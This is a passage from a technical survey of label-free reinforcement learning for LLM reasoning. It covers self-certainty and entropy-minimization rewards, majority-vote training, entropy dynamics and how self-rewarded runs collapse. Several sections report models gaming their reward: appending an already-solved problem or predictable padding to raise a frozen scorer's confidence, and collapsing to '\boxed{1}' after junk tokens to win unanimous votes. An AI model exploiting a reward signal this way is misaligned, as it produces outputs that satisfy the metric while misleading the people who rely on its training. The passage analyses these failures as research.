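| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Reference answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

On mathematics, Intuitor came close to GRPO with reference answers but did slightly worse than the majority vote. Its lead on code is more surprising because it trained only on mathematics problems. However, it lost its lead on LiveCodeBench when the training setup or model changed. Without the KL penalty, Intuitor scored 8.1%, below the untrained model. On Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 19.0%, compared with 20.0% for GRPO with reference answers, and on the 14-billion-parameter model both scored about 30%. On CRUXEval, Intuitor still led by about four points on both larger models.

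Intuitor made nearly all its gains in mathematics in the first ten updates, reaching 61.8% on MATH-500 and 81.1% on GSM8K, slightly above its final scores. The remaining updates, out of about 58 in one pass through the problems, added nothing on these two tests, although the LiveCodeBench score kept rising. Such a fast gain suggests that the model was learning how to respond, not new mathematics. This is clearest for Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose GSM8K score rose from 0.2% to 71.1%. Before this training, it mostly wrote repetitive nonsense when given a chat-style prompt.

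Zhao and colleagues also ran some of the controls that many papers in this area lack. A random reward made Qwen2.5-3B much worse in their set-up, so Intuitor's gains there would not have come from just any reward. Intuitor also raised the MATH accuracy of a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from 30.2% to 37.2%, compared with 37.4% for training with reference answers. This result is more convincing than another gain on Qwen because Shao and colleagues had found that OLMo 2 models improved substantially only with gold rewards. But the base Llama-3.2-3B model stayed near zero, probably because it could not handle the chat template.

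The trainer also has to choose which model computes the confidence. Zhao and colleagues compared a fixed scorer, a frozen copy of the base model, with the current policy, which changes during training. With the fixed scorer, the policy learned after about 100 updates to append a second problem, already solved, to its answer. Such text is easy to predict, so it raised the average self-certainty, like the padding described above. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. With the current policy as the scorer, training remained stable.

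Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer prevents this kind of exploitation, but their results with larger models give reason to doubt that. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B already tended to answer the question and then start on an unrelated one. This tendency grew stronger under the original Intuitor recipe, even though the scorer was the current policy. The researchers stabilized training by simplifying the prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling more rollouts. Updating the scorer may therefore help, but it does not remove the incentive to add predictable text.

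In the smaller model, confidence remained informative to the end of the run. After Intuitor training, self-certainty separated correct from incorrect MATH-500 responses better than after GRPO with reference answers. But optimizing self-certainty directly, by passing the gradient through it, raised accuracy only at first, and accuracy then collapsed.

Training on self-certainty can also prepare a model for training with a verifier. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with Intuitor for one pass through MATH and then with reference answers for another. The model scored 67.2% on MATH-500, compared with 64.4% after two passes with reference answers. Averaging the advantages from self-certainty and reference answers within one run gave 63.2%, no better than reference answers alone.

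### Lowering entropy with and without reinforcement learning

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, tested three ways to lower a model's entropy without any labels:

- EM-FT samples responses from the model and directly minimizes the token entropy along them. It resembles supervised fine-tuning, except that the text is the model's own.
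- EM-RL uses negative entropy as the only reward in reinforcement learning.
- EM-INF leaves the weights alone. It adjusts the scores behind each next-token distribution as the model writes, so that the distribution becomes less uncertain.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, EM-RL matched or outperformed GRPO and a similar algorithm, RLOO, both trained on 60,000 labelled examples. EM-INF brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to the level of GPT-4o and other leading models of 2024 on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems. It used about a third as much computation as self-consistency.

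EM-INF changes no weights, so its gains must come from abilities the model already had. Much of EM-RL's gain probably comes from existing abilities too, as Karan and Du's sampling results suggested for RLVR.

RENT uses the same token-entropy reward as one version of EM-RL, and it improved models from both the Mistral and Qwen families. This is evidence that the effect is not confined to Qwen, though a Mistral model can also gain from learning to format its answers.

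*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) trained a model by minimizing entropy on one unlabelled prompt for ten steps, with no reinforcement learning. The method came from an earlier study of RLVR with a single training example, which found that minimizing entropy alone could improve reasoning. One prompt without an answer contains almost no mathematics to learn from, so gains on other problems must come from a general change in how the model responds, such as committing to its most likely continuation or finishing within the length limit.

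### Rewarding the probability of the whole response

Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, derived RLSC from majority voting. They argue that a vote selects the most probable output, so a trainer could skip the vote and maximize the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical:

$$F = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

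$F$ reaches its maximum of 1 when the model always writes the same response. It is computed over whole responses, whereas a majority vote counts only final answers. Suppose four differently worded chains of thought reach the correct answer, 25, with probability 0.1 each, and a single chain reaches 40 with probability 0.25. The remaining probability is spread thinly over other responses. The answer 25 wins the vote by 0.4 to 0.25, but RLSC gives its highest reward to the chain that ends in 40.

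RLSC also runs into a numerical problem with long responses. Li and colleagues recommend the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) + \alpha\big)\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy and $\alpha$ is a small constant such as 0.1. A 500-token response has a probability of only about 0.007 even if every token has a probability of 0.99. The weights on such responses all lie between 0.1 and 0.107, so the loss treats them almost equally. Raising all sampled responses equally has no expected effect on the policy. The model's confidence therefore contributes little to the update on long responses, which makes it hard to credit confidence with the gains.

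Li and colleagues used RLSC to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the AIME 2024 questions for 10 or 20 steps, with 16 samples per question. Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 72.6% on MATH-500, and from 13.3% to 26.7% on AIME 2024, a difference of four problems. But Shao and colleagues had brought the same model to about 70% on MATH-500 with random rewards, and nearly as high with a meaningless prompt and no training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the original model often fails to work properly under their direct evaluation. On GPQA, where guessing among four options gives 25%, their models scored between 15.8% and 24.1% both before and after training, which suggests that many answers were unreadable. Without a random-reward run or a better prompt for the untrained model, the results do not show that RLSC improved reasoning.

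### Better formatting without more correct answers

*No Free Lunch* gives the best evidence on what the early gains consist of. Zhang and colleagues trained several Qwen base models on MATH with self-certainty, negative token entropy and length-normalized log-probability as rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, although Qwen2.5-Math kept improving. They also sorted Qwen2.5-3B's MATH-500 responses by whether the answer was correct and whether it was in the required format.

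| Training step | Correct, right format | Correct, wrong format | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

A benchmark that accepts only correctly formatted answers would record a gain of 28 problems by step 20. Counting every correct answer, the model had gained nothing by then, and by step 40 it had lost 30. (Zhang and colleagues report the final total as 235, but the counts in their own breakdown add up to 261. They appear to have swapped the totals for right and wrong answers.)

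This breakdown shows that formatting can easily account for a gain from confidence rewards, but it covers only one model, so it does not prove that formatting explains every such gain. Anyone reporting a gain can check by also extracting and scoring the answers in badly formatted responses.

Zhao and colleagues used the same base model, problems, batch size and KL penalty for Intuitor, but their model's accuracy stayed near its peak. The number of updates before a decline therefore seems to depend on details such as the learning rate and prompt. When Zhao and colleagues tripled the learning rate, Qwen2.5-7B improved briefly and then deteriorated.

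### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Zhang and colleagues found that confidence rewards barely helped instruction-tuned models. They suspected that these models had too little entropy left to lose, and tested the idea by blending a base model with its instruction-tuned version. If $r$ is the share taken from the instruction-tuned model, the blended weights are

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = r\,\theta_{\text{instruct}} + (1-r)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

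They then trained each blend with self-certainty. The base model, which started with an entropy of 0.81, improved clearly, as did blends with $r$ up to 0.15, where the starting entropy was 0.49. The blend with $r = 0.2$ started at 0.44 and improved little or not at all. The fully instruction-tuned model started at 0.38 and did no better.

The experiment shows that the benefit shrinks as a model becomes more like its instruction-tuned version, but not that entropy is the cause. A larger share of the instruction-tuned weights should also make a model better at following the required format, leaving fewer formatting errors to fix. If the early gains come mostly from format, such a model would benefit less whatever its entropy. Separating the two explanations would require comparing models that follow the format about equally well but differ in entropy.

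High entropy is not sufficient for a gain either, since Intuitor failed on the Llama base model. Instruction-tuned models can still improve. Intuitor raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 43.6% to 47.6% on MATH, while training with reference answers raised it to 49.4%.

Wilson and colleagues compared single updates at the start of training with the gold update. On a Qwen3 base model, the corrected cosine was 0.90 for self-certainty, or 0.97 after controlling for response length, and almost exactly 1 for majority vote. On two instruction-tuned Llama models, the length-controlled cosine for self-certainty was lower, between 0.76 and 0.79.

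### Verification, backtracking and subgoals under intrinsic reward

Training with a verifier favours checking when checked responses are more often correct, whereas training with a majority vote favours it when checked responses more often match the most common answer, which may be wrong. Suppose a model answers a problem 100 times and doesn't check its work in 80 of the responses. Of those 80, 50 make the same mistake and answer 12, while 30 give the correct answer, 15. Of the 20 checked responses, 16 answer 15 and 4 answer 12. The majority answer is then 12, by 54 to 46, so the vote rewards 50 of the 80 unchecked responses but only 4 of the 20 checked ones.

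| Rollouts | Average gold reward | Gold advantage | Average vote reward | Vote advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (80) | 0.375 | −0.085 | 0.625 | +0.085 |
| Checked (20) | 0.80 | +0.34 | 0.20 | −0.34 |

(The advantages are before division by the standard deviation.) Checking is valuable on this problem because most rollouts make the same mistake, which is also why the vote penalizes it. On problems where the majority is right, the vote would reward checking as a verifier does. The net effect depends on the mix of these two kinds of problem, which none of the majority-vote studies described here measured.

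CoVo, which rewards consistent reasoning paths, could further discourage backtracking, because a response that starts wrong and then recovers usually contains many steps that favour a different answer.

Confidence rewards affect the text in which a model checks its own reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tracked "transitional words", such as "but" and "wait", which mark a change of direction in the reasoning, and "since" and "because", which introduce more detail. Earlier work had found that models are often uncertain where they write such words, so a reward for low entropy tends to discourage them. During 80 steps of self-certainty training, the frequency of these words on MATH-500 fell from 0.054 to 0.034 in Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.007 to 0.003 in Qwen2.5-3B. In Qwen3-4B, it fell from 0.053 to 0.042 by step 40 and then levelled off.

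Zhang and colleagues suggest that losing some of these words helps at first, because the model stops hesitating and finishes within the length limit, but that losing more makes it commit to its first idea. The timing fits this account but does not prove it. The words also became rarer in the instruction-tuned model, which improved little. The counts include no run with reference answers, so training with a verifier might also have made the words rarer. Kou and colleagues found that GRPO with a verifier eliminated "wait" from a model's output while its accuracy rose. The counts also combine "because" with "wait", so they cannot show whether the model stopped backtracking or only stopped explaining its steps.

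On CRUXEval, models trained with Intuitor's confidence reward often reasoned in ordinary prose before giving the structured answer that the prompt asked for. Zhao and colleagues also trained a model on programming problems and tracked its responses to ten LiveCodeBench questions during the run. The model first learned to produce valid code and later began explaining its approach before writing the code. Ten questions are a small sample, and an explanation before code does not necessarily divide the task into subgoals. The majority-vote run on MATH barely lengthened Qwen2.5-3B's responses, while Intuitor lengthened them considerably.

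A reward for low entropy can favour longer reasoning if the extra text makes the text after it more predictable. Suppose a 200-token response has an average token entropy of 0.20, and a 20-token check with an average of 0.60 is inserted halfway through. If nothing else changes, the overall average rises to 0.24 and the reward falls. If the check makes the model more certain and the second half's average drops to 0.10, the overall average falls to 0.19 and the reward rises. But a check that wrongly confirms a mistake could make the rest of the response just as predictable as one that catches it.

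Li and colleagues reported the opposite trend for RLSC, with shorter answers and less redundant reasoning, but they did not measure it. In their main example, the printed question asks for the smallest value of $a$ for which a graph meets the line $y = 2017$ at least twice. No value of $a$ satisfies the question as printed. The trained model instead finds the largest value for which the graph meets every horizontal line, and Li and colleagues mark its answer, 2, as correct. Either the question is misprinted or the model answered a different one, so the example cannot show that the shorter reasoning was better.

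None of these studies counted verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining separately, as Gandhi and colleagues did for training with a verifier. They also did not plant errors to test whether trained models still react to a faulty step. Running that test on copies of one base model trained with gold, majority-vote and confidence rewards would show whether models use words like "wait" less because they hesitate less or because they respond less to mistakes.

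## Entropy during training: when to preserve it and when to lower it

Rewarding a model for low token entropy can raise its accuracy without any reference answers, yet many researchers who train with gold rewards try to keep entropy from falling. The two approaches can both work because entropy reflects the probability a model gives to mistakes as well as to good alternatives, and losing the good alternatives does more harm in some uses than in others.

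### Accuracy rises as entropy falls

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models from four families on mathematics or code, with no entropy bonus or KL penalty. Entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. They found that one curve described the relationship in all their runs:

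$$R = -a\exp(H) + b$$

$R$ is accuracy on validation problems, $H$ is the average token entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each model and training set. Since $\exp(0) = 1$, the predicted ceiling on accuracy is $b - a$, reached when entropy falls to zero.

In an invented run, accuracy is 30% at an entropy of 0.6 and 45% at an entropy of 0.3. The exponentials of these entropies are 1.822 and 1.350, so fitting accuracy = $b - a e^{H}$, where $H$ is entropy, gives $a$ = 0.15 / 0.472 = 0.318 and $b$ = 0.30 + 0.318 × 1.822 = 0.879. The predicted ceiling, reached at zero entropy, is 0.879 − 0.318, or about 56%. Accuracy rose 15 points as entropy fell from 0.6 to 0.3, but it can rise only about 11 more as entropy falls to zero.

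When fitted to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs, the curve predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one point. However, this does not show that losing entropy causes the gain in accuracy. Entropy and accuracy both change quickly and then level off, and learning the answer format could drive both changes. Cui and colleagues also say that the relationship may not be universal, since entropy followed different patterns in studies that used other models or data.

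### Why entropy falls

Suppose a model continues a solution with "so" 80% of the time and "but" 20% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.50 nats. If "so" leads to a correct answer half the time and "but" never does, the average reward is 0.4 and the advantages are +0.1 for "so" and −0.4 for "but". The update makes "so" more likely, and entropy falls to 0.42 by the time its probability reaches 85%. If instead "but" leads to a correct answer half the time and "so" never does, the update makes "but" more likely, and entropy rises to 0.56 by the time its probability reaches 25%.

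Cui and colleagues express this as a covariance. For a small policy-gradient step of size $\eta$ at one position, treating each token's score as separately adjustable,

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{v \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(v),\; \pi(v)A(v)\big)$$

In the example, the covariance is about +0.035 when "so" is the better choice and −0.035 when "but" is. Entropy therefore falls when tokens the model already favours tend to earn higher rewards. In a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout and closely tracked the fall in entropy. It was larger on easy prompts than on hard ones.

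The covariance formula for entropy changes has held up well. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) used it to predict entropy changes between checkpoints in 11 training runs. The predicted direction was correct in 42 of 44 cases, and the median error in the size of the change was 12.7%.

### More room for rare tokens

GRPO's upper clipping limit restricts how much training can raise the probability of rare tokens, but not of very common ones. With the usual limit of 20%, a token in a correct rollout that starts at probability 0.01 stops gaining once it reaches 0.012.

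*DAPO* (2025) raises the upper limit to 28%, a change called Clip-Higher, which lets the rare token reach 0.0128. The difference is tiny for one batch but compounds over many. If the token hit its limit ten batches in a row, its probability would reach 0.062 under the old limit and 0.118 under the new one. The lower limit stays at 20% because loosening it would let updates push rare tokens towards zero.

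Clip-Higher slowed the loss of entropy in a Qwen2.5-32B run, but its effect on accuracy is less certain. Adding it raised the AIME 2024 score from 36% to 38%, a gain of less than one problem. The full DAPO recipe raised the score from 30% to 50%, and the largest single gain, eight points, came with dynamic sampling. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives more direct evidence of the effect on entropy, which rose when the upper clipping limit was removed and fell when the lower one was removed.

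The traditional way to counter entropy loss in reinforcement learning is to add a bonus for high entropy. Cui and colleagues found this bonus hard to tune: a coefficient of 0.001 had little effect, 0.01 made entropy explode, and 0.005 stabilized entropy without improving accuracy. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a bonus that switched on and off to hold entropy near a target slowed the decline in entropy, but the target needed careful calibration.

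### Restraining the tokens that drive the loss

A small share of tokens accounts for much of the fall in entropy. Cui and colleagues scored each token by multiplying its log-probability's deviation from the batch average by its advantage's deviation from the batch average. The top 0.02% of tokens had an average score of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. They proposed two fixes, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. Clip-Cov excludes a random selection of high-scoring tokens, about 0.02% of the batch, from the update. KL-Cov keeps the highest-scoring tokens in the update but adds a KL penalty on them. The table shows average scores over seven mathematics benchmarks.

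| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

Cui and colleagues attribute entropy loss mostly to likely tokens that earn high rewards, but their scoring formula gives its highest scores mostly to rare tokens in wrong rollouts. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.5 and the average advantage is zero. A token with probability 0.99 and an advantage of +1 scores only 0.49, while a token with probability 0.01 and an advantage of −1 scores 4.1. Their fixes for entropy loss therefore mainly keep these rare tokens from being penalized.

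Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, protect useful low-probability tokens during training. They found that GRPO gradually eliminates low-probability uses of words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which can open a new line of reasoning. Adding an entropy bonus did not preserve these words. It made irrelevant words such as "cost" more common, and accuracy collapsed sooner than with plain GRPO.

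To separate plausible rare tokens from noise, Lp-Reg discards any token with less than 2% of the top token's probability and rescales the rest. If the top token has probability 0.80, the cut-off is 0.016, so the filter keeps "however" at 0.03 and discards "cost" at 0.001. A KL penalty then pulls the policy towards the filtered distribution, but only where a very unlikely token survived the filter and appeared in a wrong rollout. With Lp-Reg, Qwen3-14B-Base averaged 60.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.7 points above earlier methods, and a Qwen2.5-32B run remained stable for 3,000 steps.

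Kou and colleagues found large accuracy gains in models that almost never wrote "wait", so these results do not show that the word itself matters. Researchers also disagree about whether rare tokens need more influence. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites work that found rare tokens dominate the GRPO gradient and gave them less weight. But the two approaches overlap, because reducing a rare token's weight also reduces the penalty when it appears in a wrong rollout.

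### Training on the most uncertain fifth of tokens

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured entropy at more than a million positions in Qwen3-8B's responses to AIME questions. Entropy was below 0.01 at over half of the positions and above 0.672 at only 20%. Words at the most uncertain positions, such as "however", "thus" and "suppose", often connect steps or introduce assumptions. The paper calls the tokens at these positions "forking tokens" because the choice there can set the direction of the reasoning. The least uncertain tokens include word endings and pieces of formulas.

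They then trained Qwen3 base models with DAPO, using only the gradients from the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table compares this with training on all tokens.

| Base model | AIME 2024, all → top 20% | AIME 2025, all → top 20% | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% → 34.6% | 25.4% → 26.3% | 53.7% → 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2% → 50.4% | 38.1% → 42.9% | 61.4% → 64.4% |
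| Qwen3-32B | 55.8% → 63.5% | 45.6% → 56.7% | 66.6% → 70.7% |

Training Qwen3-8B on the other 80% of tokens alone worked much worse, which is unsurprising because updates barely change the probabilities of tokens that the model is nearly certain to write. The improvement in the larger models is harder to explain. Their responses also became longer, from 5,849 to 7,227 tokens on average for the 32-billion-parameter model, so extra computation may account for some of the improvement. A Llama model improved too, but Wang and colleagues consider that result less convincing because its AIME scores were low.

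The experiment shows where learning happens, but it doesn't show that uncertainty at those positions is always useful. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) found that high-entropy tokens come disproportionately from failed rollouts. Some high-entropy tokens mark a real choice between methods, while others occur where the model has no clear way to continue.

### The same entropy from different policies

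Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, using two correct methods equally often, and otherwise makes one of four equally likely mistakes. If each method and each mistake is a single response, the entropy over responses is 1.73. Training that removes all the mistakes and keeps both methods equally likely lowers entropy to 0.69 and raises accuracy to 100%. Training that leaves one method and one mistake, equally likely, also lowers entropy to 0.69, but accuracy stays at 50%.

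Yu and colleagues distinguish these cases by measuring entropy separately in correct and incorrect rollouts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with each of six RLVR variants. Incorrect rollouts had higher token entropy than correct ones in all 12 models, and the difference was statistically clear in 10 of them when the researchers compared rollouts for the same questions. Overall entropy did not predict which variant would be most accurate.

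One variant, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, so it is a useful test of how low entropy harms performance. The table shows greedy accuracy, then pass@64, on MATH-500.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6%, 92.8% | 36.0%, 94.8% |
| GRPO | 63.8%, 93.0% | 71.8%, 93.0% |
| KL-Cov | 62.6%, 93.6% | 68.6%, 94.0% |
| GTPO | 61.0%, 85.6% | 71.0%, 89.6% |

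GTPO's greedy accuracy was close to GRPO's, but its pass@64 was the lowest reported at both sizes. It also kept the least variety among correct solution methods. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but the drop in pass@64 is large and appears at both sizes.

### When lower entropy pays

How much a model gains from lower entropy depends on how often its favoured answer is right and how many answers the user will sample. Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time on 70% of problems, but only 20% of the time on the other 30%, where it favours one wrong answer. A single answer is then correct 48% of the time. If training makes the model always give its favoured answer, single-answer accuracy rises to 70%, but pass@3 falls from 80% to 70% and pass@16 falls from 99% to 70%. If the proportions of the two kinds of problem are reversed, even single-answer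 accuracy falls slightly, from 32% to 30%.

Cui and colleagues interpret the high covariance early in training as a sign that the model's confident choices are usually right and that it can safely commit to them, which would explain how entropy minimization can help at first. The quick early gains from confidence rewards fit this account, although better formatting explains some of them. The GTPO results support the claim that low entropy does little harm when the user draws one answer but more when the user draws many.

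Entropy is worth preserving during long training even if the user wants only one answer. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov improved single-answer accuracy in Cui and colleagues' experiments. When a policy gives nearly the same response every time, all the responses in a group receive the same reward, and the group provides no learning signal for GRPO. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes this as a self-reinforcing cycle and finds that too much supervised fine-tuning beforehand makes it worse. In Chen and colleagues' 20-pass run, the weight of problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%, leaving much less to learn from.

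However, preserving entropy does not guarantee better results. Cui and colleagues found no relationship between accuracy and the level at which they held entropy. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, Clip-Cov gave the 3-billion-parameter model its best average accuracy with some of the lowest entropy. With the same method, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as responses ran to the length limit. A slow decline in entropy can also be healthy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a run in which Clip-Cov let entropy drift from about 0.73 to 0.64 while accuracy on simple questions improved.

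With a verifier, a sensible default is to avoid losing entropy quickly during training, then lower the sampling temperature afterwards if users need only one answer. Letting entropy fall during training and raising the temperature later works less well, since Yue and colleagues recovered only part of the lost pass@k that way. Logging entropy separately for correct and incorrect rollouts helps to show whether training is removing mistakes or alternative solutions.

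A trainer without a verifier cannot make that distinction, and its own reward pushes entropy down. In the earlier group of eight rollouts, where the most common answer was wrong, gold rewards initially raise the entropy over answers because they favour a less common one, whereas the majority-vote reward lowers it.

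## How self-rewarded training collapses, and why

A reward computed from the model's own agreement or confidence can keep rising after accuracy has started to fall. Most of the majority-vote and confidence runs described so far were short or used few problems. In longer runs on large problem sets, accuracy usually rises early and then collapses, and some models end up giving the same answer to every problem.

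### A run that ended with one answer for everything

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used a majority-vote reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,400 competition problems released with DAPO. Each step used 16 problems and 32 rollouts per problem, and they tested the model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. The run went as follows:

1. For the first few hundred steps, test accuracy rose about as fast as in a run with reference answers.
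2. Accuracy peaked at around 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that the run with reference answers eventually reached.
3. Accuracy then fell. At the same time, the majority-vote reward jumped and the KL divergence from the base model rose sharply.
4. By step 1,200, the model answered every prompt with a few incoherent tokens and `\boxed{1}`.

One response from the collapsed model consists of the word "espionage", a dash and `\boxed{1}`. The majority-vote reward depends only on the boxed answer, so it did not penalize the nonsense before the box. Answering 1 to everything earns the maximum reward because all 32 rollouts agree. The tokens before the box were close to random, so token entropy was high even though the answers no longer varied. A trainer who watches only for falling token entropy could miss this kind of collapse.

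The decline did not depend on repeated problems, since by step 600 the model had seen at most 9,600 of the 17,400 problems, each once. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the same model on 12,000 easier problems from MATH, accuracy held up for about two full passes before it collapsed. They suspect that hard problems speed up the collapse because agreeing on an answer to them is much easier than solving them.

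The reasoning can also stay correct while the final answers collapse. In an example from Rahman and colleagues (2026), correct reasoning for two different problems ends in the same `\boxed{0}`, and both responses earn full reward. Comparing final answers across problems would expose this failure more easily than reading the reasoning.

### Five rewards and three kinds of failure

He et al. compared five intrinsic rewards in a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems with each reward, tuned the settings separately for each, and tested on the same three competitions. They report early gains followed by decline for all five, but the declines took different forms.

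| Reward | Failure |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, self-certainty | Gradual decline, with no collapse in the first pass through the problems |
| Sequence probability | Responses became too short |
| Negative token entropy, length-normalized log-probability | Responses filled up with repeated text |

The short and repetitive responses reflect the length biases of these rewards. A majority vote scores only the final answer, so shortening or padding the reasoning does not directly raise the reward.

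Changing the training settings mostly changed when the collapse happened. With majority voting, runs with up to eight rollouts per problem stayed stable for one pass through the training data, about 270 steps. Runs with 16 rollouts collapsed within 220 steps, and runs with 32 within 180. More rollouts make each vote more reliable, so this result would be surprising if bad labels were the main problem. He et al. suggest that more rollouts also strengthen the pull towards the majority answer.

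Splitting each batch of 64 problems into 64 separate updates caused a collapse within 20 steps. The proposed explanation is that rewards went stale between updates. But 20 steps of 64 updates each is 1,280 updates, so the model also had far more opportunity to change.

He and colleagues then combined the settings that had delayed collapse the most and trained for longer. Accuracy still collapsed at around 1,000 steps (about four passes through the problems). They conclude that collapse is inevitable for intrinsic rewards, but their evidence is a little narrower. Most of the tuning runs lasted only one pass, and training on self-certainty stayed stable at every number of rollouts they tried, although it brought little improvement.

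They also tracked how often the majority-vote reward matched the gold reward. Early in training, the lucky hits that Zuo and colleagues described keep most rewards correct even when many labels are wrong, but these hits disappear as the model's answers converge. If all eight rollouts give the same wrong answer, each gets a reward of 1 where a verifier would give 0. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of correct rewards fell almost to zero by step 200, and Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. The share stayed above 80% throughout for a model close in size to Qwen2.5-1.5B that had been fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

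### Training on one problem at a time

He and colleagues tested whether self-reward corrects mistakes or only reinforces existing preferences by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 random MATH-500 problems. They used length-normalized log-probability as the reward and trained for 100 passes with eight rollouts each.

The greedy answer went from wrong to right on two of the 25 problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its answer, but whether that answer was right did not change. The greedy answer usually ended up right if the rollout with the highest reward was correct, and wrong otherwise. On the two problems that improved, the most confident rollout was usually right even though the greedy answer was wrong at first.

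Training on a wrong answer to one problem can still improve a model's answers to others. He et al. trained a model on six problems, one at a time, where its most confident rollout was usually wrong. In each case, the model began to answer two other problems correctly. But it had also improved on those two when trained on them directly, so its confidence there already favoured the right answer. This shows that sharpening can spread between problems, but two hand-picked cases are weak evidence of how often it helps.

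### How a majority grows

He and colleagues explain this behaviour with a short calculation. Let $p$ be the probability that a response gives the majority answer. Suppose an update maximizes the expected majority-vote reward minus $b$ times the KL divergence from the policy before the update. The best possible policy multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/b}$, where $r$ is its reward, and rescales so that the total is 1. Responses with the majority answer have $r = 1$ and all others have $r = 0$, so the majority's share moves towards

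$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/b}}{p\,e^{1/b} + 1 - p}$$

With $b = 1$ and $p = 0.40$, the numerator is 0.40 × 2.718 = 1.087 and the denominator is 1.687, so the majority answer's new share is 0.64. Repeating the full step gives 0.83, 0.93 and 0.97. Each step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by 2.718.

The formula does not depend on whether an answer is correct. If the majority answer is wrong and the correct answer starts with a share of 0.30, the same four steps reduce that share to 0.18, 0.08, 0.03 and 0.01.

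### Whether the majority must reach certainty

A real update goes only part of the way to $p'$. He et al. nevertheless state a theorem that the majority's share converges geometrically to 1, with the remaining gap shrinking by a factor of $e^{-1/b}$ at each step. In the main text, they assume that the majority answer never changes and that its share rises at every step.

Those two assumptions are not enough, because a share can rise forever without reaching 0.60 if each step halves the remaining distance, as in 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.575.

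The proof in the paper's appendix makes the stronger assumption that every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to $p'$. Under that assumption, the share converges to 1. With $b = 1$, a starting share of 0.40 and updates that cover a tenth of the distance, the gap to 1 shrinks by about 4% per step at first and by about 6% per step near the end. Near the end, each step multiplies the gap by the stated factor of $e^{-1/b}$, which is 0.37 here, only if every update covers the whole distance.

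An ordinary policy gradient does not meet the stronger assumption either. In the simplest case, where training adjusts only the log-odds of the majority answer, one small update changes $p$ in proportion to $p^2(1-p)^2$. The distance to $p'$ is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$, so the fraction of that distance the update covers shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches 1. $p$ still converges to 1, but after $k$ steps $1-p$ is roughly proportional to $1/k$, much slower than geometric convergence.

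In practice, the slower rate may not matter much. When He and colleagues trained on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 rollouts per step, the share of rollouts giving the majority answer rose from 7–15% to over 98% within 50 steps.

The choice of reference model matters more. The calculation measures KL divergence from the latest policy, so the target moves up after every update. A standard KL penalty measures it from a fixed copy of the starting model, and with $b = 1$ the majority's share in the example would settle at 0.64. But trainers use much smaller weights. At the 0.005 that He and colleagues tested, the fixed target is so close to 1 that the penalty barely restrains the policy. This fits their result that the penalty delayed the collapse of the majority-vote run by only about 40 steps.

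The theorem also treats each problem separately and assumes that each problem's majority answer never changes. A model that answers 1 to everything no longer gives the original majority answer on most problems, so sharpening alone cannot explain how the run by Shafayat and colleagues ended.

### Stable with 128 problems, unstable with 512

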